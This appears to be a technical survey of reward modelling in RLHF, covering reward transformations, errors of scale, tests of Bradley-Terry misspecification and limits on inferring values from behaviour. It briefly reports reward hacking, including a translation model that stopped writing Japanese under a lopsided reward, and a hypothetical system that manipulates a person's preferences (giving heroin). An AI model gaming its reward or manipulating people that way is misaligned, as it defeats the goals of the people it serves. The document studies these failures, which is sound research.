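A badly set temperature can ruin training, and tuning it requires some way to tell that it is wrong. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained a model with 2 billion parameters using several transformations of the same learned reward. Another language model then compared the model's responses from before and after this training, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

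| Transformation of the reward | Win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Subtract the running mean, divide by the running standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Cut off beyond one standard deviation from the mean | 0.0% |
| Rescale so that the running minimum is 0 and the maximum is 1 | 67.0% |
| Logistic function of the lead over a reference response | 70.8% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that rewards should be bounded and should rise quickly at first, then level off. But the second and fourth transformations in the table both preserve the relative spacing of rewards at any given moment, so they differ only in zero point and scale, apart from drift in the running statistics. A standard deviation can't exceed half the range, so rescaling to between 0 and 1 makes rewards at most half as large as dividing by the standard deviation does, and usually much smaller. With the same λ,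 smaller rewards keep the system closer to the reference policy, where the reward model is more reliable.

In a further test that fits this explanation, raising the penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the learned reward but improved the win rate. Smaller rewards may also have stabilised the critic, an auxiliary network that predicts future reward. Fu and colleagues found a weaker benefit with a training method that has no critic.

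The spacing between rewards also affects how fast a system learns. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) took one reward function as the truth and made a version of it with smaller gaps between the rewards of typical responses but the same rankings. They compared this version with five learned reward models, which ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the system's own responses correctly. With all the rewards on a common scale, the compressed version had a variance of 0.11 across the system's responses, against 0.31 to 0.63 for the learned models, and training on it raised the true reward significantly more slowly.

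Razin and colleagues also prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to variance^(−1/3). If the variance is a thousandth as large, this lower bound is ten times as high. The disadvantage of low variance matters most in short training runs, which are common. In longer runs, training with the inaccurate reward models stopped improving the true reward sooner, and could eventually reduce it.

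### Which procedures tolerate which errors

Sun and colleagues' claim that a reward model only needs to get the order right holds for best-of-n sampling, in which the system generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, give the resulting probabilities. If ties are negligible and C(y) is the share of the policy's responses that y beats,

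probability of y after selection = n × π(y) × C(y)^(n−1)

The reward affects the result only through C, which depends only on how the reward ranks the responses. In the three-response example, keeping the best of three samples therefore gives probabilities of 4%, 26% and 70% for all three sets of rewards.

Fewer errors of scale are harmless when a policy is optimised to a fixed divergence. Rescaling the whole reward by one factor doesn't change the optimised policy, as Kallus showed, but rescaling it by a different factor for each prompt can, because the divergence limit applies to the average over prompts.

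Two other procedures change the reward before optimising it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts their mean reward and divides by their standard deviation. These steps remove any rescaling of a prompt's rewards, but generally preserve errors in their relative spacing. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that the resulting policy no longer follows the exponential formula. Balashankar and colleagues instead replace each reward with C(y), calculated from the reference policy's responses, which keeps only the order of the rewards within each prompt.

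| Procedure | One rescaling for all prompts | A different rescaling for each prompt | Wrong spacing within a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of n | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Fixed average divergence | No effect | Changes the policy | Changes the policy |
| Fixed temperature | Changes the policy | Changes the policy | Changes the policy |
| GRPO | No effect | No effect | Changes the policy if groups have three or more responses |
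| Ranks in place of rewards | No effect | No effect | No effect |

None of these procedures corrects an order error. Those that ignore the size of rewards also discard any correct information it carries.

### Prompts with different amounts of noise

Suppose two prompts, one about code and one asking for a poem, each have two equally likely responses, and the better response is worth 1 more than the other in both cases. Annotators judge the code with a rationality constant of 2 and the poems with a constant of 0.5. A reward model that assumes a constant of 1 for both infers gaps of 2 and 0.5. Each gap on its own looks wrong only in scale, but the inferred gap for code is four times the gap for poems when the two should be equal.

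At a temperature of 1, the correct policy picks the better response 73% of the time on both prompts. A policy optimised on the fitted rewards picks it 88% of the time for code and 62% for poems. If the developer fixes the average divergence at the correct policy's level, these figures become 81% and 59%. The policy then uses too much of the allowed divergence on code, and achieves 14% less improvement than it could have with the same average divergence.

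Normalising each prompt separately would make the two gaps equal, which is right in this case. But the same choices could come from annotators who judge both prompts equally well and see less difference between the poems. Normalising would then exaggerate that smaller difference. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two responses per prompt. Whether their total rewards are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, GRPO turns them into −0.71 and 0.71, although the second pair shows a larger improvement. Some developers therefore subtract the mean but don't divide by the standard deviation, which brings back the sensitivity to noise.

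Balashankar and colleagues examined a reward model's scores for 100 responses to each of ten prompts and found that the relation between score and rank varied considerably by prompt. They call this miscalibration, but the true distribution of quality may also vary by prompt, so the variation doesn't show that the scores misrepresent people's values. Training on ranks improved the trade-off between win rate and divergence on two of three tasks and matched the best existing methods on the third. However, win rate counts narrow and large wins equally, so it doesn't measure what the method loses by ignoring how much better one response is than another.

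### Adding rewards for several goals or people

Developers often train one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, then add the results. Suppose response A is worth 3 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, while B is worth 1 and 3. B has the higher total, 4 to 3. If annotators judge helpfulness twice as consistently as the model assumes, its rewards come out twice as large, and A has the higher total, 6 to 5. The reward models are wrong only in scale, but their sum ranks the responses in the wrong order, and changing the temperature can't correct that.

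*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that when GRPO adds rewards together, the reward that varies more has more influence on the training signal. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the training signal are 0.20 and 0.98. In one experiment, the researchers trained a Llama model to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability, which varied more. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. A language model used as a judge preferred its output to the untrained model's only 36% of the time. Normalising each reward before adding them raised this to 69%.

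The same problem arises with rewards that don't come from human choices. *Two is better than one* (2026) combines a reward based on voting among answers with one based on the model's certainty. When the researchers added the two before normalising, the certainty reward contributed about ten times as much to the training gradient as the voting reward. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) normalises its auxiliary rewards before adding them to the main one.

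Normalising each reward separately prevents arbitrary differences in scale from deciding the result, but it can't recover how much each goal matters, so the developer has to supply the weights. With only A and B in the group, each response gets a positive score on one goal and an equal negative score on the other, so they tie, although B is better. Liu and colleagues found that even large weights may not produce the intended priority when one goal is much easier to achieve. They got better results by withholding the easier reward until the response met a threshold on the harder goal.

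Errors of scale also matter when people's rewards are averaged, because people who choose more consistently get larger inferred rewards and so have more influence on the average. Normalising each person's rewards doesn't solve this, because it assumes that everyone cares equally. If one person values A above B by 1 and another values B above A by 2, normalising produces a tie, although the average of their actual rewards favours B.

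### A risky option against a safe one

An error in the most extreme values alone can reverse a choice between a gamble and a certain outcome. Suppose a system can give a safe answer worth 0, or a risky one with a 90% chance of being worth 1 and a 10% chance of being harmful. If the harm is valued at −8, the risky answer averages 0.1 and is the better choice. If it is valued at −10, the average is −0.1 and the safe answer is better.

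Under the logistic curve, people would prefer the harmful outcome to the safe one about once in 3,000 choices if the harmful outcome were worth −8, and about once in 22,000 if it were worth −10. Few data sets could distinguish these rates, so the decision depends on how the model extrapolates. It also depends on which curve the analyst assumes. An analyst who used a normal curve (s = 1) to convert the logistic choice shares for 1 and −10 back into values would get 0.62 and −3.9, and would pick the risky answer.

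### Sensitivity near certainty

Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, analyse this weakness for pairs that nobody has compared. If choices depend only on reward differences through a link function F, the model predicts

P(A over B) = F( F⁻¹( P(A over C) ) + F⁻¹( P(C over B) ) )

For the Bradley-Terry model, a small change in P(A over C) changes the prediction by that amount times

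P(A over B) × P(B over A) / ( P(A over C) × P(C over A) )

The denominator approaches zero as people become unanimous about A and C, so the multiplier can be very large. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that it has no upper limit for any smooth, symmetric curve that rises from 0 to 1.

In the paper's example, people choose A over C 99% of the time and C over B 2% of the time, so the model predicts that they would choose A over B 67% of the time. The multiplier is about 22, meaning that a small error in the A-over-C share produces an error about 22 times as large in the prediction. If the trained model puts that share at 98.01% instead of 99%, the prediction falls to 50%. If it puts the share at 99.99%, the prediction rises to 99.5% (the paper prints 96%, which doesn't match its formula). If A and B are equally likely under the reference policy and the temperature is 1, the predictions also give how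 often the optimised system would produce A when it produces either A or B.

To look for this effect in practice, Xu and Kankanhalli used DPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In each data set, the first animal beat the second in 99% of comparisons. The rate at which the second beat the third varied between data sets from 0% to 100%, in steps of 5 percentage points, and the first and third were never compared. The researchers trained three models on each data set and prompted each model 200 times to choose between two animals.

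The models' preferences swung from near 0% to near 100% after comparatively small changes in the data. But some swings occurred where the theory doesn't predict them, which Xu and Kankanhalli suggest may reflect the model's existing biases or difficulties in training. The steps were also too coarse to test the theory closely. The predicted preference for the first animal over the third jumps from 0% to 84% in a single step, as the second animal's share rises from 0% to 5%. The experiment shows that DPO can react abruptly to strong preferences, but it doesn't establish that the Bradley-Terry formula is the cause.

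### Flattening the top of the scale

One way to reduce this sensitivity is to give less weight to differences among responses that are already good. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) consider two responses that beat a good reference response 99% and 99.9% of the time. At a temperature of 1, optimising the Bradley-Terry reward multiplies the second response's probability relative to the first's by about ten, although people would probably see little difference between them.

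They replace the reward with

u(y) = log logistic( r(y) − r(reference response) )

which is the log of the probability that y beats the reference response. The odds between the two responses then change by a factor of only 1.01. Subtracting the reference reward is essential, because each prompt's zero point is arbitrary and a curved transformation would otherwise depend on it. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set the reference at the 85th percentile of rewards for the original model's responses. For harmlessness, they used the reward of a standard refusal.

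The transformation also changes the result of adding rewards for different goals. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their summed Bradley-Terry rewards are equal, but with transformed rewards, training multiplies the odds of the balanced response over the other by 1.8. If judgements of the two goals are independent, the sum of the transformed rewards is the log of the probability that a response is good on both.

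In experiments with a small PaLM 2 model, the transformed rewards gave better results on the two goals combined at every level of divergence. Wang and colleagues compared the methods across a range of penalties, so the improvement must come from the change in spacing between rewards rather than a difference in overall scale. People may care less about differences at the top of the reward range than Bradley-Terry rewards imply, or reward models may make more mistakes there. Flattening the top would help in either case, so the experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

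## How to detect that a preference model is wrong

A developer who learned that the Bradley-Terry model was wrong could estimate the link function, model each annotator's reward separately, or use only the ranking of responses. Developers can detect some errors of this kind from people's choices, if people compare enough related options enough times, but choices provide no evidence of other errors.

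### Adding up log-odds

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of choosing A over C equal r(A) − r(C). For any three options, therefore,

log-odds of A over C = log-odds of A over B + log-odds of B over C

Suppose people actually follow the normal curve with s = 1, and the values of A, B and C are one unit apart. They choose A over B 84.1% of the time, and B over C equally often. Both choices have log-odds of 1.67, so the logistic model predicts log-odds of 3.34 for A over C. But people choose A over C 97.7% of the time, which has log-odds of 3.76. The analyst can see from this mismatch that the logistic curve is wrong, without knowing the true values. Inverting the normal curve gives differences of 1 between A and B, 1 between B and C, and 2 between A and C, which add up.

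Detecting this mismatch takes a lot of data, because log-odds of 3.34 correspond to a share of 96.6%, only about a percentage point below the true share. To have an 80% chance of detecting it with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the analyst needs about 2,600 comparisons of each pair. If the steps were half as large, the analyst would need about 45,000 of each.

The table applies the same check to three earlier examples: the population in which half the people are indifferent; the technical, plain and poor answers; and three of the responses from Shapira and colleagues' counterexample.

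| Options | First over second | Second over third | First over third | Sum of the two steps | Direct log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal curve, equal steps | 84.1% | 84.1% | 97.7% | 3.34 | 3.76 |
| X, Y and Z, half of people indifferent | 69.0% | 69.0% | 74.1% | 1.60 | 1.05 |
| Technical, plain and poor answers | 51.9% | 89.8% | 68.6% | 2.26 | 0.78 |
| M, L and N | 64.4% | 98.0% | 5.6% | 4.48 | −2.82 |

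All four rows contradict the Bradley-Terry model. A different rising curve would fit the first two, but not the last two.

The additivity check can miss two errors that cancel. The normal curve raises the direct log-odds above the sum, while disagreement between people usually lowers them below it. The check also misses a wrong rationality constant, because the constant multiplies all the log-odds by the same factor. Finally, the check needs comparisons of all three pairs among three options, so it could not be used in the earlier example where sparse comparisons put B above A. Annotators there had not compared all three pairs for any three options.

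### Cyclic residuals and a formal test

With many options, an analyst can check all the triples together by finding the scores whose differences come closest to the observed log-odds. The gap that remains between those differences and the log-odds is the cyclic residual. In the normal-curve example, the best scores put A and B 1.81 apart and B and C 1.81 apart, which misses each of the three log-odds by 0.14. Around the loop from A to B to C and back to A, the observed log-odds add up to −0.42, but the model requires 0. For M, L and N, they add up to 7.3.

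Some residual always arises by chance, so the analyst needs to know how much is too much. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, give a formal test. It uses the scores from rank centrality, written here as π. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, every compared pair satisfies

(π(A) + π(B)) × P(A over B) − π(A) = 0

The test squares the left-hand side, adds up the squares over all compared pairs, and rejects the model if the total is too large. On average, the square of an observed share of wins overestimates the square of the true probability. If A wins Z of k comparisons, Makur and Singh therefore estimate the squared probability as Z(Z − 1) / (k(k − 1)). This formula needs at least two comparisons, so the test skips any pair with only one.

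Let ε be the typical (root-mean-square) distance between the true choice probabilities and those of the closest Bradley-Terry model. Makur and Singh prove that, with n options and every pair compared k times in each order, the smallest ε that any test can reliably detect is a constant times 1/√(nk). With k = 2, 1/√(nk) is 0.07 for 100 options, which requires 19,800 comparisons, and 0.02 for 1,000 options, which requires about two million.

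An analyst who compares only randomly chosen pairs needs a number of comparisons proportional to just kn log n, but the test becomes less sensitive. Makur and Singh average the error over all possible pairs, so if each option meets only d others, the typical error among the compared pairs has to be around 1/√(dk), apart from constants and logarithms, for the test to detect it. With d = 50 and k = 2, that is 0.10. The test also provides no information about pairs that nobody compared, which are the ones a reward model has to judge during training.

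A model that passes the test may still rank items in the wrong order. Makur and Singh show that a departure proportional to 1/√n can make the ranking by π differ from the Borda ranking. If k is fixed, the smallest detectable departure shrinks at the same rate, so the test may miss an error that changes a ranking. With enough data, the test will also reject models whose errors are too small to matter. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) extends the method to any chosen link function, with the same threshold when every pair is compared, so an analyst can test the normal and logistic curves on the same data.

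It is easier to test a preference model for a specific suspected error than for errors in general. Yan (2025), in *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates*, adds terms to the reward difference for circumstances such as which option came first. One comparison per pair is enough, because every comparison helps to estimate the effect of presentation order. In a simulation where order mattered, the largest error in the ordinary Bradley-Terry scores stopped shrinking as the number of options grew, even though the number of comparisons grew too.

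This method can't separate every bias from the scores. Suppose each option has its own unrestricted score, and the added term is a difference between fixed attributes of the two options, such as their lengths. The scores can then absorb the effect completely, so we can't tell from the data whether people value length or are biased by it.

### Predictions for new comparisons

Developers can also test a reward model's calibration on comparisons they kept out of training. They group these comparisons by the size of the predicted reward gap, then compare the predicted and actual shares of choices that favor the higher-reward option in each group. Suppose people's choice probabilities follow the normal curve and the fitted rewards are 1.7 times the true ones, which is close to the best fit a logistic model can achieve. For pairs with a true difference of 1, the model predicts 84.6% and the actual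 share is 84.1%. For a true difference of 2, it predicts 96.8% and the actual share is 97.7%. About 2,400 comparisons with true differences near 2 would usually reveal the error, and each can use a different pair.

A preference model can be well calibrated and still be wrong. A neural network may have stretched its reward scale until its predicted shares matched the observed ones, which makes the calibration perfect but leaves the spacing of the rewards wrong. Errors can also cancel within a group. In the earlier example, annotators picked the better response 88% of the time for code and 62% for poems. A model that predicts 75% for both is calibrated on average, so developers should also check each kind of prompt separately. Finally, calibration only measures how well the model predicts people's choices, so it can miss errors about their values. In the 55/45 population, the model correctly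 predicts that A wins 52.4% of comparisons, although B has a much higher average value.

Another predictive check compares the Bradley-Terry model with one that estimates a separate win rate for every pair. If the unrestricted model predicts new comparisons better, the Bradley-Terry model fails to capture a pattern in the preferences. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (Huang, Sun and Yang, 2026) applied this check to comparisons of 20 language models on 80 questions in eight categories. Two other language models, GPT-5 and a version of Prometheus, judged all 190 pairs of models on each question and on four paraphrases of it.

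They combined the held-out check with three measures of fit: the overall gap between the Bradley-Terry model and the data, the largest error for any one pair relative to chance, and the cyclic residual. They called a category likely misspecified if at least two of the four checks raised a warning, and possibly misspecified if only one did.

| Judge | Data used | Likely misspecified | Possibly misspecified | No strong warning | Bradley-Terry loss minus unrestricted loss |
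|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | All | 2 | 2 | 4 | −0.001 |
| GPT-5 | Fewest cycles overall | 0 | 3 | 5 | −0.007 |
| GPT-5 | Fewest cycles per question | 0 | 2 | 6 | −0.007 |
| Prometheus | All | 0 | 3 | 5 | −0.003 |
| Prometheus | Fewest cycles overall | 0 | 4 | 4 | −0.004 |
| Prometheus | Fewest cycles per question | 0 | 2 | 6 | −0.005 |

The Bradley-Terry model predicted held-out comparisons slightly better on average than the unrestricted win rates in every row, but this is weak evidence that it is right. Estimating a win rate from m comparisons adds about 1/(2m) to the loss through chance, or 0.02 when m is 25. The Bradley-Terry model estimates far fewer numbers, so it can be somewhat wrong and still predict better. In the normal-curve example, predicting 96.6% instead of 97.7% adds only 0.002 to the loss. The unrestricted win rate for that pair would need roughly 200 comparisons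 to do better.

The rows with fewer cycles come from Huang and colleagues' proposed remedy, which discards the versions of a question whose comparisons contain the most cycles. Discarding data that contradict a model will make the model fit better. Some independent evidence supports the remedy, since keeping only the 25 most consistent sets of comparisons in each category brought the rankings closer, on average, to a public ranking based on human votes. But if the cycles came from real disagreement about what is good, the remedy would remove the evidence of that disagreement. Huang and colleagues also warn that these checks miss systematic bias, because a judge who always favours longer answers can be perfectly consistent.

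### Data with one judgement per pair

Most training data for reward models contain two responses to each prompt and a single judgement between them. The observed win rate for each pair is therefore 0% or 100%, and a model with a separate win rate for each pair cannot predict choices on new pairs. No three responses have all been compared with one another, so there are no log-odds to add up, and Makur and Singh's test would skip every pair. The developer can still check calibration and compare how well different link functions predict held-out choices, but both checks rely on the reward model's features to connect different pairs.

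Collecting three responses to each prompt would help, even without repeated judgements. Suppose an existing reward model, trained on other data, labels the responses A, B and C from best to worst, and a different annotator judges each pair. Some sets of three judgements will form a cycle by chance. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A is exactly as likely as the reverse cycle, however good each response is. In the normal-curve example, the first cycle occurs in 1.6% of cases and the reverse in 2.5%. If every prompt were like this one, about 4,400 prompts and 13,000 judgements would usually be enough to detect the difference.

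Repeated judgements are more informative because they can also show whether people disagree with one another or contradict themselves. A developer could collect them for a small test set and leave the main training data unchanged.

### Refitting with other assumptions

A sensitivity check measures how much the results depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm or rule out. The analyst refits the model with, for instance, a normal curve, a logistic curve and an allowance for careless answers. Raw rewards from different curves are in different units, so the analyst should first compare how the models order the responses, by counting the pairs whose order changes. The analyst can then rescale the rewards to the same spread and look for changes in the gaps between them.

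Fitting the same data with different curves can expose errors that no test of fit would find. In the example with three compared pairs among four responses, the logistic model ranks B above A and the normal model ranks A above B, although both fit the data perfectly. This disagreement is a reason not to rely on the order of A and B, though it doesn't show which curve is right.

Priors can be varied more smoothly by raising them to a power γ. Elsemüller, Olischläger and colleagues (2023) describe this method in *Sensitivity-Aware Amortized Bayesian Inference* and credit it to Kallioinen and colleagues. A larger γ makes the prior stronger, and γ = 1 leaves it unchanged. Raising a normal prior to the power γ divides its variance by γ. The table applies the method to the two options from the earlier example of uneven data, starting from a standard normal prior.

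| Power γ | Estimate for 4 wins in 5 | Estimate for 35 wins in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.71 |

Weakening the prior reverses the order, so the order depends on the prior as well as on the choices. The analyst can also raise the likelihood to a power, which acts like changing the number of comparisons.

Refitting a large model many times takes a lot of computation. Elsemüller and colleagues instead train a neural network on simulated data covering many priors and likelihoods, so that it can produce the posterior for any of them almost instantly. In one experiment it produced 162,000 posteriors. They also train several networks with the same setup and suggest that if the networks' outputs match on simulated data but differ on real data, the real data are probably unlike anything the assumed model would produce. They tested the method on problems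 such as disease outbreaks and climate forecasts, but not on reward models.

Agreement between refits is weaker evidence when the preference models are more alike. For example, if every model assumes that all annotators share one reward function, the refits can all agree on a ranking that disagreement between annotators has distorted.

### Corrections that no available reward explains

Another check is to look for signs that the class of reward functions is too small. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot arm to correct its path. If the person wants the arm further from their body, but the robot's reward function includes only distance from the table, the robot may learn to stay low because the push also moved the arm closer to the table.

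Their method compares the push with the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. Someone who wanted the arm closer to the table would push it straight down. A push that goes mostly sideways is an inefficient way to lower the arm, which suggests that the person wanted something else. The estimated rationality constant for a correction is

β = k / ( 2 × ( |actual push|² − |gentlest sufficient push|² ) )

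where k is the number of dimensions of the push. With k = 7 and a squared push of 10, β is 3.5 if a squared push of 9 would have been enough, and 0.39 if 1 would have been enough. The robot converts β into a probability that the correction concerns something its reward function includes, based on earlier corrections whose purpose the researchers knew. The lower this probability, the less the robot learns from the correction.

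Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct one feature of how a robot arm carried a cup: its height above the table, its distance from the person or the angle of the cup. The researchers then varied which features the robot's reward function included. The estimated β was significantly higher when the function included the feature the person meant to correct (p = 0.0017). When that feature was missing, the corrections still noticeably changed the features the function did include, so a robot that treated those changes as intentional would have inferred the wrong preferences.

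A second study compared this method with ordinary learning, which treats every correction as reliable. Another 12 people corrected a robot arm that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle, and in half of the tasks the robot's reward function lacked the relevant feature. Participants first saw the correct path, so they knew what the robot should learn. When the feature was missing, the new method brought the robot's behaviour significantly closer to the correct path (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, the difference was not significant, though a study of 12 people could have missed a modest one. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046).

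The method only protects the robot from learning something false. It doesn't identify the missing feature, and a low β could also mean that the person is clumsy. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach to full demonstrations and found both missed errors and false alarms. Twelve people moved a cup of coffee past a laptop while keeping the cup away from their bodies, but the robot's reward function ignored that distance. From one starting position, none of the available reward functions explained the movements well, and the robot's confidence was correctly low. From another, some people's paths also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot became confident that they cared about it.

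The false alarm involved a feature that the robot's model included. When asked to keep the cup close to the table, most people lowered it gradually, but the robot's reward function gave more reward for lowering it at once. A single demonstration therefore looked irrational, although all 12 together indicated the right feature.

Bobu and colleagues expect missed errors to become more common as reward functions become more flexible, because a flexible function can explain almost any single input. Only a large and varied set of inputs would show that no single function explains them all. This is a serious limitation for language models, whose reward functions are large neural networks. A developer can still estimate β separately for different kinds of prompt and, where it is low, check whether the task is hard to judge or the reward model is missing something.

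### Why a perfect fit can accompany wrong values

All these checks compare a model with what people do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone cannot determine values, even if the analyst knows what a person would do in every situation.

We can describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The analyst sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). Without assumptions about the planner, this behaviour rules out no reward function, because a planner could ignore the reward and always act in the observed way. Whatever a system does, its loss under some reward function is therefore at least half of the largest loss possible.

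In the Boltzmann model, replacing β with −β and every reward r with −r leaves βr, and therefore every choice probability, unchanged. A person who values A above B and usually chooses A behaves exactly like one who values B above A but usually chooses the option they value less. Analysts rule out the second interpretation by assuming that β is positive, but no choice data can confirm that assumption.

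Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and argue that this doesn't help. Any such pair contains enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But three absurd pairs are almost as simple as that:

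- a planner that ignores the reward, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
- a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the reward from the previous pair multiplied by −1

Each takes only a few extra lines of code once the behaviour is known. Reversing both the true planner and the true reward also adds very little code, so simplicity can't distinguish people's values from their opposite.

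Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. For example, it has to specify why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People from different cultures disagree about what counts as irrational, and even one person's view can change over time, which suggests that behaviour doesn't determine these details. The results also depend on the programming language, because a language designed for the purpose could give the true pair the shortest description. They therefore restrict their claim to languages in which operations such as reversing a sign are short.

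Two reward functions that predict the same behaviour are not interchangeable, because a system that maximises one may do the opposite of what the other rewards. This is unlike physics, where, as *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out, two theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice.

One reply is that people seem to solve this problem every day. They judge what others want and when others are making mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people must share normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what is worth wanting and what counts as reasonable. They think a small number of these, with enough data, might allow a system to infer the rest. On this reading, value learning may still be possible despite the result, but some of the assumptions have to come from outside the data.

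Another possible reply is to have the person and the system cooperate in an assistance game, where the system is uncertain about the reward and assumes the person knows it and is trying to communicate it. *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* objects that people don't know their own reward functions. Someone might refuse heroin when asked, but ask for more after being given it. A system that treats both answers as rational has to find a reward function that justifies both, and under one such function, the system should give the person heroin before asking. In a response to the post, the researcher Rohin Shah agrees that updating on all reward functions while assuming people are rational would be "very strange and probably unsafe". Shah claims only that a system that plays an assistance game optimally has no reason to manipulate what it learns, relative to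 its own prior. If the prior and the rule for updating it are wrong, the system can still learn the wrong values.

### Evidence from outside the choices

Suppose someone sets an alarm every evening and switches it off every morning to go back to sleep. They may value getting up early and be weak-willed in the morning, or value the sleep and be too optimistic in the evening. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so a reward model trained on that behaviour would be the same whichever one is true.

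One way to tell them apart is to use tasks with known rewards. Researchers could pay the person to do things at set times and see whether they put off tasks that they would clearly gain from. The researchers could then use what they learn about how the person plans to interpret the alarm. This assumes that the person wants the money and plans the same way when nobody is paying.

Asking the person is easier, but an answer is also behaviour and may depend on whether the person is asked in the evening or the morning. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions changes what people say about their values. So the analyst has to assume that some answers, perhaps those people give when calm and well informed, are more reliable than others.

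Assumptions about rationality can also come from judgements about particular situations. In an example from *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, repeatedly ordering the same dish is good evidence that someone likes it, but much weaker evidence if they owe money to the mobster who owns the restaurant. An analyst might assume that people usually choose well in simple, familiar decisions with immediate results, and treat conflicting choices elsewhere as possible mistakes. Horter and colleagues' method relies on this kind of judgement, since it uses a language model to classify which choices reflect a bias.

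Each kind of evidence relies on different assumptions. If the paid tasks, the person's considered answers and their choices in simpler decisions all suggest that they want to get up early, that conclusion is wrong only if several separate assumptions are wrong in the same direction.
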